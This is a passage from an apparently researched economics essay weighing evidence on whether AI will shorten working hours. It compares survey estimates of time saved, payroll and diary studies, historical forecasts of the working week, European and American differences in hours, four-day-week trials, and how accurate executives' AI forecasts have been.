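| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI | 1.2 |
| Bick and colleagues | American AI users, November 2024 | 2.2 |
| Codreanu and colleagues | American and British scientists | Nearly 7 |
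| London School of Economics and Protiviti | Workers and executives in several countries | 7.5 |

The hours in the first four rows are converted from percentages, and those in the last two are as reported. Part of the gap comes from differences in who answered. Scientists spend much of their time reading, writing and coding, which AI does well, while a national sample includes people who used it once that week to draft an email. Google's involvement in the study of scientists may also matter, since it sells AI tools.

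All of these figures are workers' own estimates. Workers have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and those who enjoy a tool may overestimate the time it saves. Some will also overlook the time they spend checking its answers. The larger estimates are nearly enough for a four-day week of 32 hours, so many respondents could already be working one if the estimates were accurate and workers kept the time they saved.

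### Whether AI users work fewer hours

Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to Denmark's official employer records of pay and hours to check whether the saved time shortens anybody's week. The first round of surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, according to the abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The economists used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in hours among workers who took up chatbots with the change among similar workers who did not. This removes any trend that affected both groups. They also used differences in whether employers encouraged chatbots, which depend less on a worker's own enthusiasm.

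Chatbots had no measurable effect on hours or earnings in any occupation. The first version of the study ruled out effects larger than 1 percent, so it would probably have detected a 3 percent fall in hours if users had taken all the time they saved as time off. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found the same result with later data. A summary of that longer analysis, still titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. The result also held for intensive users, early adopters and workers who reported large gains, which makes light use of the tools a less likely explanation.

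However, recorded hours can fail to show small changes, which diaries are better at capturing. A salaried employee who finishes early on Friday or answers messages in the evening may have the same hours on record as before.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used American diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. They measured exposure by comparing the abstracts of important AI patents with official descriptions of each occupation (Emory Business, *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday*, 2025). A job counts as exposed if a patent describes software that does what the job description lists. In highly exposed jobs, the workday lengthened by almost 10 percent, or about 48 minutes on an eight-hour day. People gave up time with others more than screen time.

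The study offers three explanations for the longer hours. AI makes an hour of work more valuable, which raises the reward for working longer. It also lets employers monitor staff more closely, and it may leave workers with worse alternatives, so they accept longer days to keep their jobs. Consistent with the last explanation, the effect on hours was larger where workers had little bargaining power and the gains went to firms or customers.

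These results don't necessarily contradict the Danish ones. The diaries capture unpaid work at home that payroll records leave out, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones. But the diary study has the weaker design for judging generative AI, because only about a year of its data comes after ChatGPT's release and occupations exposed to AI changed in other ways over those two decades, for example through remote work. Exposure is also an imprecise guide to use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures of exposure explain only about half of the variation in how much workers use the technology.

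*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same software developers before and after they adopted AI, at a company that had told them to double their output. The researchers used the times developers submitted or reviewed code to estimate when they were working. After adopting AI, developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1. The share of activity far outside their usual hours rose from 7 to 11 percent, and the time between their first and last action each day lengthened by about 40 minutes.

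The researchers warn that these measures overstate any increase in hours. A developer who submits twice as many pieces of code leaves twice as many timestamps, so working days that once left no record may now appear active. The data are therefore better evidence against a much longer week than for a slightly longer one. They also show no sign of a shorter week, even though developers at the company were using AI heavily.

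### Where the saved time goes

Some of the time that AI saves goes to new tasks. In Denmark, employers gave workers new duties such as producing content, connecting AI to other systems and checking its work, according to the University of Chicago's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). A customer-service agent who drafts replies in half the time may now spend the time saved reviewing a chatbot's replies.

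AI can also create work faster than people can finish it. About 41 percent of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an example of how a backlog can grow. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system, it produced five possible explanations in two days and ranked the team's own first. A laboratory still has to find out which of the five is right. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that scientists increasingly have to choose what deserves laboratory time, because ideas have become easier to produce without experiments becoming easier to run.

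Employers can also keep the five-day week and raise their targets. If a target rises faster than output per hour, people have to work longer to meet it. The developers told to double their output would have had to work longer unless AI doubled their output per hour. An information technology worker interviewed for *AI in the Workplace* (2026) said that hours would change only if people were "supposed to do the same amount of work" after AI was introduced.

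An employer can also keep output the same and employ fewer people. Suppose AI cuts the work of a ten-person team from 400 hours a week to 360. The company could give everyone a 36-hour week, or it could leave one post empty when somebody resigns and keep the other nine people on 40 hours. The second option saves a tenth of the wage bill, while the first saves nothing if pay stays the same. There is little sign of shrinking workforces in the American totals so far, since unemployment fell from 4.5 percent to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026. But hiring was slow, and employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year and none in November.

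Some jobs also require a person to be present no matter how quickly the work gets done. In the same interviews, six workers in customer-facing jobs expected no change in their hours because AI does not determine when customers arrive. Healthcare workers reported working 50 to 75 hours a week. Five of them expected AI to shorten their hours, while three expected the same hours with less strain because they would still be responsible for their patients. Both groups were small, and their answers were predictions rather than reports of what had happened.

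How people use generative AI at home suggests that employers' decisions matter a good deal to working hours. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied the browsing histories of more than 200,000 American households, according to UCLA Anderson Review. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the habits of the people who chose it, they used each household's browsing before the release to predict how useful it would find the chatbot. They found that households that adopted generative AI spent substantially more time on leisure browsing and no less on productive tasks. People can choose how to spend the time they save at home, but employers usually decide what workers do with time saved at work.

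### What employers expected and what they got

Employers' expectations have mostly run ahead of measured results. At the company that asked developers to double their output, the number of pull requests, or batches of code submitted for review, jumped by about 36 percent when a developer adopted AI. About a third of that jump came from being active on more days. Comparing developers within the same calendar month, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, reduces the jump to about 15 percent. Both estimates are far below a doubling, though output may have kept rising after adoption, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the code is.

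Some other companies laid off large numbers of employees because they expected dramatically higher productivity, and the results so far have been mixed, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. An employer that overestimates the gain and cuts too many jobs leaves the remaining staff with more work. If the ten-person team above loses two people while AI saves only a tenth of the work, the other eight each have to work 45 hours.

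The London School of Economics and Protiviti valued the 7.5 hours a week saved in their survey at about £14,000 a year for each worker who used AI. An employer gets that money only if the worker fills the hours with equally valuable work or the company pays for fewer hours. Workers in the American national survey reported saving less than a third as much time. An executive who planned staffing around the higher figure would expect nearly one job in five to become unnecessary, compared with about one in twenty on the American estimate.

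### Which results could change

The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot that answered one question at a time. Companies now also use AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with little supervision. An agent that completes a task frees more time than a chatbot that helps with it, so the next Danish survey could show effects that the earlier ones did not. The diary study's data end even earlier, in 2023.

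Low adoption also keeps the averages small. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed American adults had used AI for work in the previous week, up from about three in ten in late 2024, according to the writer Dror Poleg. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that in 80 percent of occupations, and for 40 percent of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in most of those cases fewer than half do.

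If use doubled to eight in ten workers and each saved as much time as today's users, AI would save about 4.3 percent of all working hours, or roughly an hour and a half of the average American week. That is about twice today's saving but a seventh of the 30 percent cut that Dimon expects. For hours to fall that far, savings per worker would also have to grow several times over, and employers would have to turn them into time off. The Danish employers did not do so with the first 3 percent.

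## How the forecasts score and why hours fell less than expected

Executives' forecasts about AI can't be judged for years, but most of the older forecasts can be judged now. The last column of the table shows which of the four steps from a machine to a shorter week went wrong. "Leisure share" means people took less of the gain as time off than the forecaster assumed. "Schedule" means nobody with the power to shorten hours did so, or an employer shortened them and later reversed the change.

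| Forecaster | Role | Made | Horizon | Forecast | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme | Employer | 1917–19 | No date | Six-hour day will spread | Eight-hour day stayed standard | Schedule |
| Steinmetz | Engineer | 1923 | 100 years | Four hours a day will do all essential work | Eight-hour day stayed standard | Nothing as a capacity statement, leisure share as a forecast |
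| Polakov | Engineer | 1923 | 99 years | Two hours a day | Eight-hour day stayed standard | Leisure share |
| Ford | Employer | 1926 | "Comparatively short" | Five-day week throughout industry | Standard within about 20 years | Nothing |
| Gary | Employer | 1926 | No date | Five-day week is impractical | Standard within about 20 years | Expected too little from productivity |
| Keynes | Economist | 1930 | About 100 years | 15 hours a week | 35.4 for British men in 2011 | Not due until 2030 |
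| Kellogg's managers | Employer | 1930 | No date | Six-hour day will transform industry | Their own plant gave it up by 1985 | Schedule |
| Seligman | Journalist | 1954 | 25 years | 32 hours a week | 35.7 per job in 1979 | Leisure share |
| Executives at the automation hearings | Employers | 1955 | About 10 years | Little change | Factory week stayed near 40 hours | Nothing |
| Nixon | Politician | 1956 | "Not far off" | Four-day week | Five-day week | Leisure share, schedule |
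| Groves | Technology executive | 1958 | No date | Three-day week | Five-day week | Leisure share |
| Froomkin | Economist at IBM | 1965 | Up to 100 years | 20 hours a week | | Not due until 2065 |
| Automation commission | Executives, unions, academics | 1966 | No date | Slow, irregular decline | Slow decline | Nothing |
| Kreps | Economist | 1967 | 13 years | 1,800 hours a year | 1,853 | Little |
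| Kahn | Futurist | 1967 | 33 years | 1,700 to 1,900 hours a year | 1,878 | Nothing |
| De Grazia | Political scientist | 1967 | 33 years | 31 hours a week, perhaps 21 | 43.3 for full-time men, 37.2 for women | Leisure share, productivity |
| Burck | Journalist | 1970 | "A long time" | People will work as hard as ever | Slow decline | Nothing |
| Ma | Technology executive | 2017 | 30 years | 16 hours a week | | Not due until 2047 |
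| Dimon | Bank executive | 2025 | 20 to 40 years | Three and a half days a week | | Not due until 2045 to 2065 |
| Musk | Technology executive | 2025 | 10 to 20 years | Work optional | | Not due until 2035 to 2045 |

### Patterns by role and horizon

Nine of the forecasts of a large cut in working hours are old enough to judge, and only Ford's came true. The other forecasts that came close were all for a slow fall in hours or almost none.

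Leverhulme and Kellogg's managers expected too much change in working hours, and Gary, who in 1926 forecast no change, expected too little. The executives at the 1955 hearings made much the same forecast as Gary and were right, mainly because American hours fell quickly between 1913 and 1950 but slowly afterwards.

Economists did best when they extended the recent record, as Kreps and the commission did. Keynes reasoned from human needs, and his forecast for 2030 is far off with four years to go. The engineers gave the shortest working days because most of their figures described what productive capacity would allow, rather than what they expected to happen.

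The yearly fall in hours that a forecast implied is a better guide to whether it succeeded than the forecaster's job is. Kahn's range implied a fall of 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year, and the commission's expectation implied 0.3 to 0.4 percent. Seligman's forecast implied 0.9 percent, Keynes's 1.2 and Polakov's 1.4. The long-run average across countries is just under 0.5 percent. Ford's forecast is the exception. It succeeded even though hours had to fall 1.3 percent a year to go from 48 to 40 between 1926 and 1940, but only because of the Depression and a federal law.

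Such an error grows much larger over a long horizon. If a forecaster expects hours to fall by 1 percent a year and they fall by half a percent, actual hours will be 13 percent above the forecast after 25 years and 65 percent above it after a hundred. But the forecasters who looked a century ahead also made bolder predictions, so the few cases in the table are not enough to separate the effect of a long horizon from the effect of a bold forecast.

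Most of these forecasts of hours, other than de Grazia's, were wrong about the leisure share. None of the forecasts, including de Grazia's, failed for lack of machines, and slow productivity growth explains only a small part of his error.

### Which forecasts people remember

The table cannot give a success rate, because the forecasts that survive are mostly those that later writers found worth quoting. A prediction of a two-hour day is more likely to be reprinted a century later than a commission's remark that hours would continue to fall slowly, however accurate the remark proved. Later writers also turned statements about capacity into forecasts, as with Steinmetz's four hours and Kreps's 22-hour week.

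The surviving statements of employers who wrongly expected no change are also a selective sample, because people who favour shorter hours collect them. Sandwichman, in *Why You Can't Have a Shorter Workweek*, sorts 21 arguments against shorter hours into eight categories and points out that they contradict one another. Some opponents argued that a shorter week would reduce output, while others argued that workers would produce just as much and so create no jobs for the unemployed. The collection is useful evidence of what opponents argued, but its compiler chose the examples to embarrass them. Under arguments from inevitability, it includes a forecast that the 30-hour week would be widely established by 1980. Such a forecast can serve as an argument against legislation because people who believe that shorter hours are coming anyway have little reason to pass a law.

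These biases probably make forecasters look less accurate than they were. They do not affect the finding about the leisure share, which comes from records of hours and productivity.

### Why people took so little of the gain as time

The forecasts by Keynes and Fortune both required a leisure share of about 40 percent. The actual share was a little under a quarter in the long run across countries, and about 11 percent in the United States from 1950 to 1980. An explanation therefore has to cover why the share was modest in most countries and why it was smaller in the United States.

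Boppart and Krusell attribute the long-run fall in hours to an income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect. They proved that only one class of preferences makes hours fall at a steady rate while the economy grows steadily. With such preferences, hours can fall slowly for 150 years without tastes changing or anyone preventing workers from choosing more leisure. If the British men's working week shrank by half a percent a year, it would fall from 48.1 hours in 1931 to about 29 in 2030, nearly double Keynes's figure. The model does not explain why the two effects are so close in strength.

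In *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?*, the labour economist Richard Freeman argues that Keynes underestimated the substitution effect, as most economists did until late in the twentieth century. The essay appears in a collection on Keynes's forecast edited by Lorenzo Pecchi and Gustavo Piga. The effect is clearest among married women. Their husbands' rising incomes gave them a reason to stay at home, but their own rising wages gave them a stronger reason to take jobs. Between 1970 and 2005, American hours per worker fell by 1 percent while the share of adults in work rose by 12 percent, so hours per adult rose by about 11 percent.

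Keynes may also have generalised from the wrong kind of rich person. *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision* (Harford, 2015) summarises an argument by the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo. A gentleman of the 1920s who lived on income from capital lost no pay by spending the afternoon at his club, so he felt only the income effect. A partner in a modern New York law firm may be just as wealthy, but she earns her money by the hour and gives up a large fee whenever she stops working. For Keynes's forecast to be right, ordinary workers had to behave like the gentleman, although their extra income would come from higher wages.

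Even unearned income seems to reduce work only slightly. Economists who studied lottery winners and heirs put the elasticity of hours with respect to unearned income at −0.03 and −0.11, so doubling such income would cut hours by roughly 2 to 7 percent. These results may understate the long-run effect, because a winner's employer keeps the same schedule and the winner's friends are still at work.

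Freeman adds that unequal pay strengthens the substitution effect. Few people will give up their evenings for a promotion that brings a $2,000 raise, but many more will for one that brings $50,000. He reports that Americans in occupations with more unequal pay work longer hours, and that the same pattern holds across rich countries. Most of the rise in inequality came too late to explain why American workers took only a small share of productivity gains as time off in the 1950s and 1960s. Inequality is a better explanation of why annual hours stopped falling after 1980.

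Hours may also have fallen less than expected because many Americans gained too little to work less. Government Executive (2016) argues that the prosperity Keynes predicted has arrived but bypassed most people, who therefore cannot afford shorter weeks. That cannot explain why the people who gained most work the longest. According to Harford, the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that leisure grew for both men and women between 1965 and 2005, but that the best educated and highest paid went against the trend.

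One reason could be that their work became more pleasant. The economist Benjamin Friedman told Government Executive that many top earners find meaning in their jobs and don't see extra hours as much of a burden. Freeman argues more broadly that work is attractive, citing surveys in which unemployment reduces happiness more than a loss of income does. That finding shows that people want a job, but it doesn't show that they want to work forty hours a week. Pleasant work is a plausible explanation for the hours of lawyers and professors, but a weak one for those of factory workers, whose week has stayed at about 40 hours since the war.

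New goods and rivalry between consumers could affect everyone's working hours. The British economist Richard Layard argues that people work too much because they want to earn more than their peers. He likens overwork to pollution because one person's raise makes the neighbours feel poorer, and when everybody works harder to keep up, nobody gains in rank. Layard thinks a tax of about 60 percent on extra earnings would be a reasonable remedy, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *European Vacation*. Rivalry is hard to measure because spending records don't show whether someone bought a better car to impress the neighbours or simply wanted one.

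Competition between firms can also lengthen the week. In 2006 the German union IG Metall, which had led the campaign for shorter hours, let Volkswagen extend its 29-hour week to 33 or 34 hours with no rise in pay, which cut hourly wages by 12 to 15 percent. In return the company promised to invest in its German plants and not to move the work to cheaper countries. But Germany, with its large export industries, still had some of the shortest hours in the rich world. Freeman puts the average week in 2005 at 27.6 hours in Germany and 34.7 in the United States, counting holidays as zero hours. Foreign competition can slow or reverse a cut in hours, but it has not pushed countries towards the same working year.

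### Europe and the United States

New goods, office computers and foreign competition reached Western Europe as well as the United States, so they cannot explain why working hours in the two diverged. The sociologist Juliet Schor (2025) told a Senate committee that between 1973 and 2019 the United States took under 8 percent of its productivity gains as shorter hours and Britain took 13 percent, while Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands took between 25 and 38 percent. Schor campaigns for a 32-hour week, but her British figure is close to the 16 percent that Crafts's data imply for men from 1931 to 2011. Keynes expected a share near the top of the continental range.

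Prescott (2004), in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?*, attributed most of the difference to taxes. Taxes on earnings and spending weaken the substitution effect. In a country with a 60 percent rate, someone who produces another €100 of output can consume only €40 of it. His model gives the fraction of available time that people work:

Fraction worked = 1 / (1 + α × c / ((1 − θ) × (1 − t)))

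Here α measures how much people value leisure, c is consumption as a share of output, θ is capital's share of output, and t is the combined tax rate. Prescott set α at 1.54 for every country, assuming that Europeans and Americans have the same tastes. With c at 0.77 and 1 − θ at 0.68, a tax rate of 40 percent gives about 25.5 hours of work for every 100 available, and a rate of 60 percent gives about 18.6.

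The Minneapolis Fed's article compares the model's predictions with actual weekly hours, which Prescott averaged over all people of working age, including those without jobs.

| | Tax rate, early 1970s | Actual hours | Predicted hours | Tax rate, mid-1990s | Actual hours | Predicted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 52% | 24.6 | 24.6 | 59% | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| France | 49% | 24.4 | 25.4 | 59% | 17.5 | 19.5 |
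| Italy | 41% | 19.2 | 28.3 | 64% | 16.5 | 18.8 |
| United Kingdom | 45% | 25.9 | 24.0 | 44% | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| United States | 40% | 23.5 | 26.4 | 40% | 25.9 | 24.6 |

The model fits Germany remarkably well, but it predicts a fall in American hours, which actually rose. Prescott attributes the error to tax reforms in the 1980s that halved the rate on a second earner's income, a change the 40 percent figure does not capture. The model's prediction for Italy in the 1970s is nine hours too high, and he suggests that cartels held down employment there.

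Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote argue in *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (2005) that people respond to pay less strongly than the model requires. For the model to explain the whole gap, a 10 percent rise in take-home pay would have to increase hours by 7.5 to 9 percent. Most estimates for men are near zero, and about 2 percent is generous. Women respond much more, and taxes could account for the whole difference in hours between American and European married women. Overall, Alesina and colleagues think taxes explain at most half of the gap.

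Comparing countries suggests a tax effect of similar size. The economists Steven Davis and Magnus Henrekson found that a tax rate 12.8 percentage points higher was associated with 122 fewer hours of paid work per adult each year. At that rate, the 19-point difference between Germany and the United States in the 1990s would account for about 3.5 hours a week, slightly more than half of the gap in working hours between them. But high-tax countries also tend to have strong unions and strict labour laws. When Alesina and colleagues controlled for either of these in data that followed countries over time, the effect of taxes disappeared.

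They give most weight to unions and regulation. When European industries declined in the 1970s and 1980s, unions asked for shorter hours to share out the remaining jobs, under slogans such as "work less, work all". France cut its legal week to 35 hours in 2000, when tax rates were not rising. Legally required holidays account for about 80 percent of the difference in weeks worked between the United States and Europe, and 30 percent of the difference in total hours. These percentages are an accounting result, and the holiday laws may exist partly because voters want long holidays.

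Europeans worked about as much as Americans until the late 1960s, which is evidence against a long-standing cultural difference as the reason they now work less. Weaker unions can explain only part of the slow fall in American hours, because hours were already falling slowly in the 1950s, when union membership was near its peak. The Gallup poll of that time also found that most manual workers did not want a four-day week. Europe's unions made more difference because they asked for time off while jobs were disappearing, and because laws and national agreements extended what they won to other workers.

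Collective decisions may also help people get hours they already want. A free Friday is worth more when friends and family have it too, so each worker may prefer the usual week when acting alone, even if all of them would prefer a shorter one together. Alesina and colleagues call this effect a social multiplier. They found that people were slightly happier in countries that required more holiday. This fits both the multiplier and Layard's argument about rivalry, but they warn against basing policy on the finding.

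Recent evidence suggests that most European workers do not want longer hours. After the pandemic, employment returned to its earlier level, but average hours per worker did not. Astinova, Duval and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Decline in Average Hours Worked in Europe*, found that this drop in hours continued a long-term trend and came mainly from shorter hours within groups of workers, not from a changing mix of workers. The hours people said they wanted also fell, and the economists named higher income and wealth as the likely main cause, according to Euronews (2025). A separate European Central Bank study found that only about 10 percent of workers wanted more hours.

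The decline is now slow in Europe too. *Who wants to work more?* (Berson and Weissler, 2025) found that hours per employee in the euro area were 1.8 percent lower in late 2024 than ten years earlier, a fall of less than 0.2 percent a year. The gap in hours between Europe and the United States also depends on which European countries economists include. Prescott found that Americans worked 50 percent more than Germans, French and Italians. *Hours Worked in Europe and the United States* (Bick, Brüggemann and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2019) measured hours consistently in 18 European countries and found that Europeans worked 14 percent less than Americans. It attributed a quarter to a half of that gap to differences in education, and a similar share to differences in weeks worked.

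The comparison is a limited test of forecasts about the working week. Alesina and colleagues estimate that a shorter normal week accounts for only about a quarter of the difference in hours per person between the United States and either France or Germany, and that holidays and lower employment account for the rest. Even the countries whose leisure share came near Keynes's range did not take that leisure mainly as the shorter week he described.

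### What the four-day-week trials add

Trials of a four-day week test whether employers can shorten hours when they choose to. In the best known, the British pilot of 2022, at least 54 of the 61 organisations still had the policy a year after the results, and at least 31 had made it permanent, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024). These counts cover nearly all the organisations, but only 28 agreed to take part in the more detailed follow-up, and those pleased with the change had more reason to do so.

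The German trial of 2024 shows how firms ended up in such a group. *The 4-Day-Week in Germany* (Backmann, Hoch and colleagues, 2024) reports that 278 companies expressed interest. The organisers chose 51, turning away those that planned to cut pay in proportion to hours or squeeze 40 hours into four days. They also required the support of senior managers or works councils. Forty-five organisations set out to try the four-day week, in a country with more than three million registered firms.

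In the German trial of a four-day week, weekly hours fell by 3.95 on average and working days by 0.45, so the typical employee did not gain a whole day off. *German firms tested 4-day workweek* (Wrede, 2024) reports that only about a third of the 41 organisations in the final analysis cut the week by a full day's hours, while about half cut it by less than 10 percent. Revenue and profit did not change significantly from the year before. If employees started from a 40-hour week, they had to bring in about 11 percent more per hour to keep revenue steady, before allowing for inflation. At an ordinary productivity growth rate of 2 percent a year, that increase would take about five years.

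The labour economist Enzo Weber doubts that shorter hours caused the whole gain, because the firms also reorganised their work. Just over half changed their meetings and a quarter brought in new digital tools, which they could have done on a five-day week. Ford's and Kellogg's trials left the same uncertainty. Weber also expects that packing work into fewer hours will eventually leave too little time for conversation and creative thinking, which a six-month trial would miss. The German researchers used comparison groups of employees who kept their old hours. People on the shorter schedule slept 38 minutes more a week, but the researchers found no strong evidence of fewer sick days.

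Individual firms have had mixed results with four-day weeks. *A CEO gave his employees Fridays off* (Lin, 2026) reports that revenue at the marketing company Brick Media was up about 160 percent three years after it gave staff Fridays off. Resignations fell from six in 2022 to none in the first ten months of 2026. But the company hires more people when work increases rather than giving each person more, and its profit margins stayed flat, so the revenue growth is not evidence of higher output per hour. Safeguard Global, which handles payroll and hiring for other companies, dropped its compulsory four-day week. *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (Fortune, 2026) reports that some employees worked longer from Monday to Thursday to earn the day off and burned out, while others secretly worked on Fridays.

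Steffen Kampeter, head of Germany's main employers' association, said that companies with international competitors had deliberately stayed out of the trial. He called four days at full pay "just a significant wage increase", which most firms could not afford. Revenue held steady at the participating firms, so his objection does not hold for them, but the trial did not test it at the firms that stayed out. Those firms are also the most likely to face the pressure that lengthened Volkswagen's week.

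Public employers and many services face other limits on cutting hours. Henley Business School's *Henry Ford cut working hours as productivity rose* points out that people with a free Friday would expect shops and other services to stay open for them, and that the British government has tried to stop local councils paying five days' wages for four days' work. Ford faced neither limit, because it could stockpile cars for the weekend and close the plant without anyone's permission.

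## How much weight executives' AI forecasts deserve

An executive who forecasts that AI will shorten the working week is predicting both how much work AI will be able to do and that people will respond by working less. Company leaders have recently been fairly good at predicting what AI can do. Older forecasts of a short week were wrong mostly because people took much less of the productivity gains as time off than the forecasters assumed.

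### Forecasts of what AI can do

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months arrived in six to eighteen months.

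Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. Todd expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such results. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

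Eighteen months is a short test, and progress was unusually fast throughout. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It lasted, so optimistic forecasts were more accurate than they would have been in a slow period.

In other checks, the errors were closer together. The research group Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40 percent against an actual 40.7, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 75 percent,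 progress they expected to take a year would take sixteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By August 2026 this anonymous website had settled five of the twelve prominent forecasts it tracks, and only one had come true, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It marked forecasts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as missed. The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as slightly optimistic. Five forecasts are also too few to give a reliable success rate, especially when they were chosen for their prominence.

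Todd also finds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, a result that matters more for working hours. Many people who underestimated the technology were therefore right about its economic effects so far.

### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant.

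If Amodei meant the whole industry's code, his forecast failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* checked after six months and found the industry well short, although nobody can precisely measure the share of code that AI writes. In late 2024, Google said AI generated more than 25 percent of its new code.

Anthropic's own code is a more favorable test of the forecast. Seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. Only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Anthropic published higher figures in 2026. The Brazilian developers' site iMasters reported them in *Anthropic admite* (2026), and Montoro (2026) reported them in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic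 en septiembre*, an article on the company's stock market prospectus.

| Date | Months after the forecast | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | One month before | Under 10% | iMasters |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% | iMasters |
| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% | Montoro |

The share probably passed 90 percent between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, or eight to twelve months after the latest date Amodei gave. That is close to the slow end of Todd's rule. The measures may not match exactly, since the prospectus does not define a "contribution".

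A reader in 2025 could rely less on Amodei's account of the present than on his forecast. That autumn he told the software executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he replied "on many teams". Redwood Research concluded that his offhand statements deserve little trust unless something more precise backs them up, and it gave more credit to specific claims in the company's formal documents. A prospectus is one such document, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

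In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is small for a forecast made ten years ahead, but it would make a forecast of three to six months consistent with almost any outcome.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of code is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's estimate for a broader measure, which is far below the share of code. Montoro also reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Redwood Research explains that code volume overstates productivity because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so the total rises much faster than useful output. A 45-fold productivity gain would let an engineer finish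 a 40-hour week's work from 2024 in under an hour. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of the code. One reader replied that developers still have to vouch for whatever they merge, so the gain should be larger, perhaps fourfold.

Amodei made the same point about jobs in September 2025. He said people had thought his forecast was wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

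### Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars

Musk's forecasts about Tesla's cars cover a longer period than Todd's and involve machines on public roads. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year, a forecast that Fortune (2024) described as false. Between 2013 and 2024 he made more than two dozen such dated forecasts and missed nearly all of them. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he expected Tesla to achieve autonomy by the end of that year.

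Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020, but Tesla didn't open a robotaxi service until June 2025, in Austin, with a safety monitor in each car. By November 2026 it was running cars without monitors in eight cities in Texas and Florida. These cars had driven about 3.3 million miles unsupervised by October 2026.

Fortune reported that Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty, argued in 2024 that forecasts of mass job losses from AI would prove as unrealistic as those about robotaxis. His comparison now supports the milder conclusion that such changes can come many years late and start small.

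Amodei's forecast took about three times as long to come true as he said, and Musk's 2015 forecast took at least five times as long. A plausible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's engineers could adopt a new coding tool the day it was ready, while a driverless car has to cope with rare events on the road and get regulators' approval. Musk expected regulators to add a year. A shorter working week is more like a driverless car than a coding tool, since millions of employers would have to change their schedules.

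### Calibration and commercial interest

Executives also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), the finance economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey used ten years of surveys in which American finance chiefs forecast the stock market's return over the next year. Each gave a range that should have had an 80 percent chance of containing the actual return, but only 36 percent of the ranges did. Those whose ranges were too narrow also tended to be overconfident about their own firms' prospects, and their firms invested and borrowed more.

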